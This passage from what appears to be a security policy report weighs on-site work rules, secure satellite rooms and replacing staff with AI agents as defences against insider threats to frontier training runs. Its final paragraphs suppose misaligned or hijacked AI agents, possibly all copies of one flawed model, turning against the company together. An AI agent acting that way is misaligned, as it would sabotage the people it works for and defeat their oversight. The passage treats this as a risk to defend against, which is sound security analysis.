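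The table compares full attendance with three less sweeping arrangements. Its judgements are rough, and they assume that the company enforces each arrangement properly.

| Arrangement | Threats it mostly removes | Threats that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on site | Onlookers at home; impostors using laptop farms | Genuine employees who steal or sabotage; hidden recorders; poisoned data from vendors |
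| On site only for those who can alter a frontier run | Changes to the run through a stolen or shared account | Sabotage by the people in the room; leaks of insights by everyone else; poisoned data from vendors |
| Approved secure rooms in several cities | Onlookers; personal devices; impostors, if guards compare faces | Genuine employees who steal or sabotage; what people remember; hidden recorders, in more places |
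| Fewer people with access, as agents take over tasks | Some leaks and grudges | Misaligned or hijacked agents; the few people who instruct them |

Requiring only the employees who can change a frontier training run to work on site would lose the fewest staff of the three options. Suppose 150 of a company's 3,000 employees can change the run's code, data or settings. With the same turnover as before, a rule for all 3,000 would lead to 42 extra departures a year, and a rule for the 150 would lead to about two. The company would have to configure its systems to accept changes to the run only from computers in the controlled room. The rule would also have to cover the cluster administrators and executives who can override the ordinary permissions.

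Working on site makes night-time failures harder to handle. If a run on 100,000 processors stops and the engineer on call needs 45 minutes to reach the office, the idle processors cost about $150,000 at $2 an hour each. The company could staff the room around the clock, or it could let the engineer restart an unchanged run from home but require them to come in to change anything.

**Secure rooms in several cities.** A company could keep a researcher it needs in London or Zurich by building a secure room there. This resembles RAND's ISL4 rule on approved offices. However, a small room in another city may have few people who understand the work, so even with locks and cameras, colleagues would be less likely to notice suspicious behavior.

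Replacing some staff with AI agents would leave fewer people in a position to do harm. If each person with access has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 18% with 200 people and about 5% with 50. But the agents that replace the other 150 also pose a risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which deals with government agencies, argues that the danger from a misaligned model can be indistinguishable in practice from that posed by human staff, and that programmes for managing insider risk have not yet adapted. The agents may also all be copies of one model. A flaw in that model would be present in every copy and could turn them all against the company on the same day, which is unlikely to happen with 200 employees.

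Fewer people would also be left to notice something odd or refuse a bad order. An attendance rule has no effect on an AI agent, which already runs on the company's servers, but it can still apply to whoever instructs the agent. A company could let staff direct agents from home for most work, but require any instruction that would change a frontier run to come from the controlled room, after a second person there has read it.
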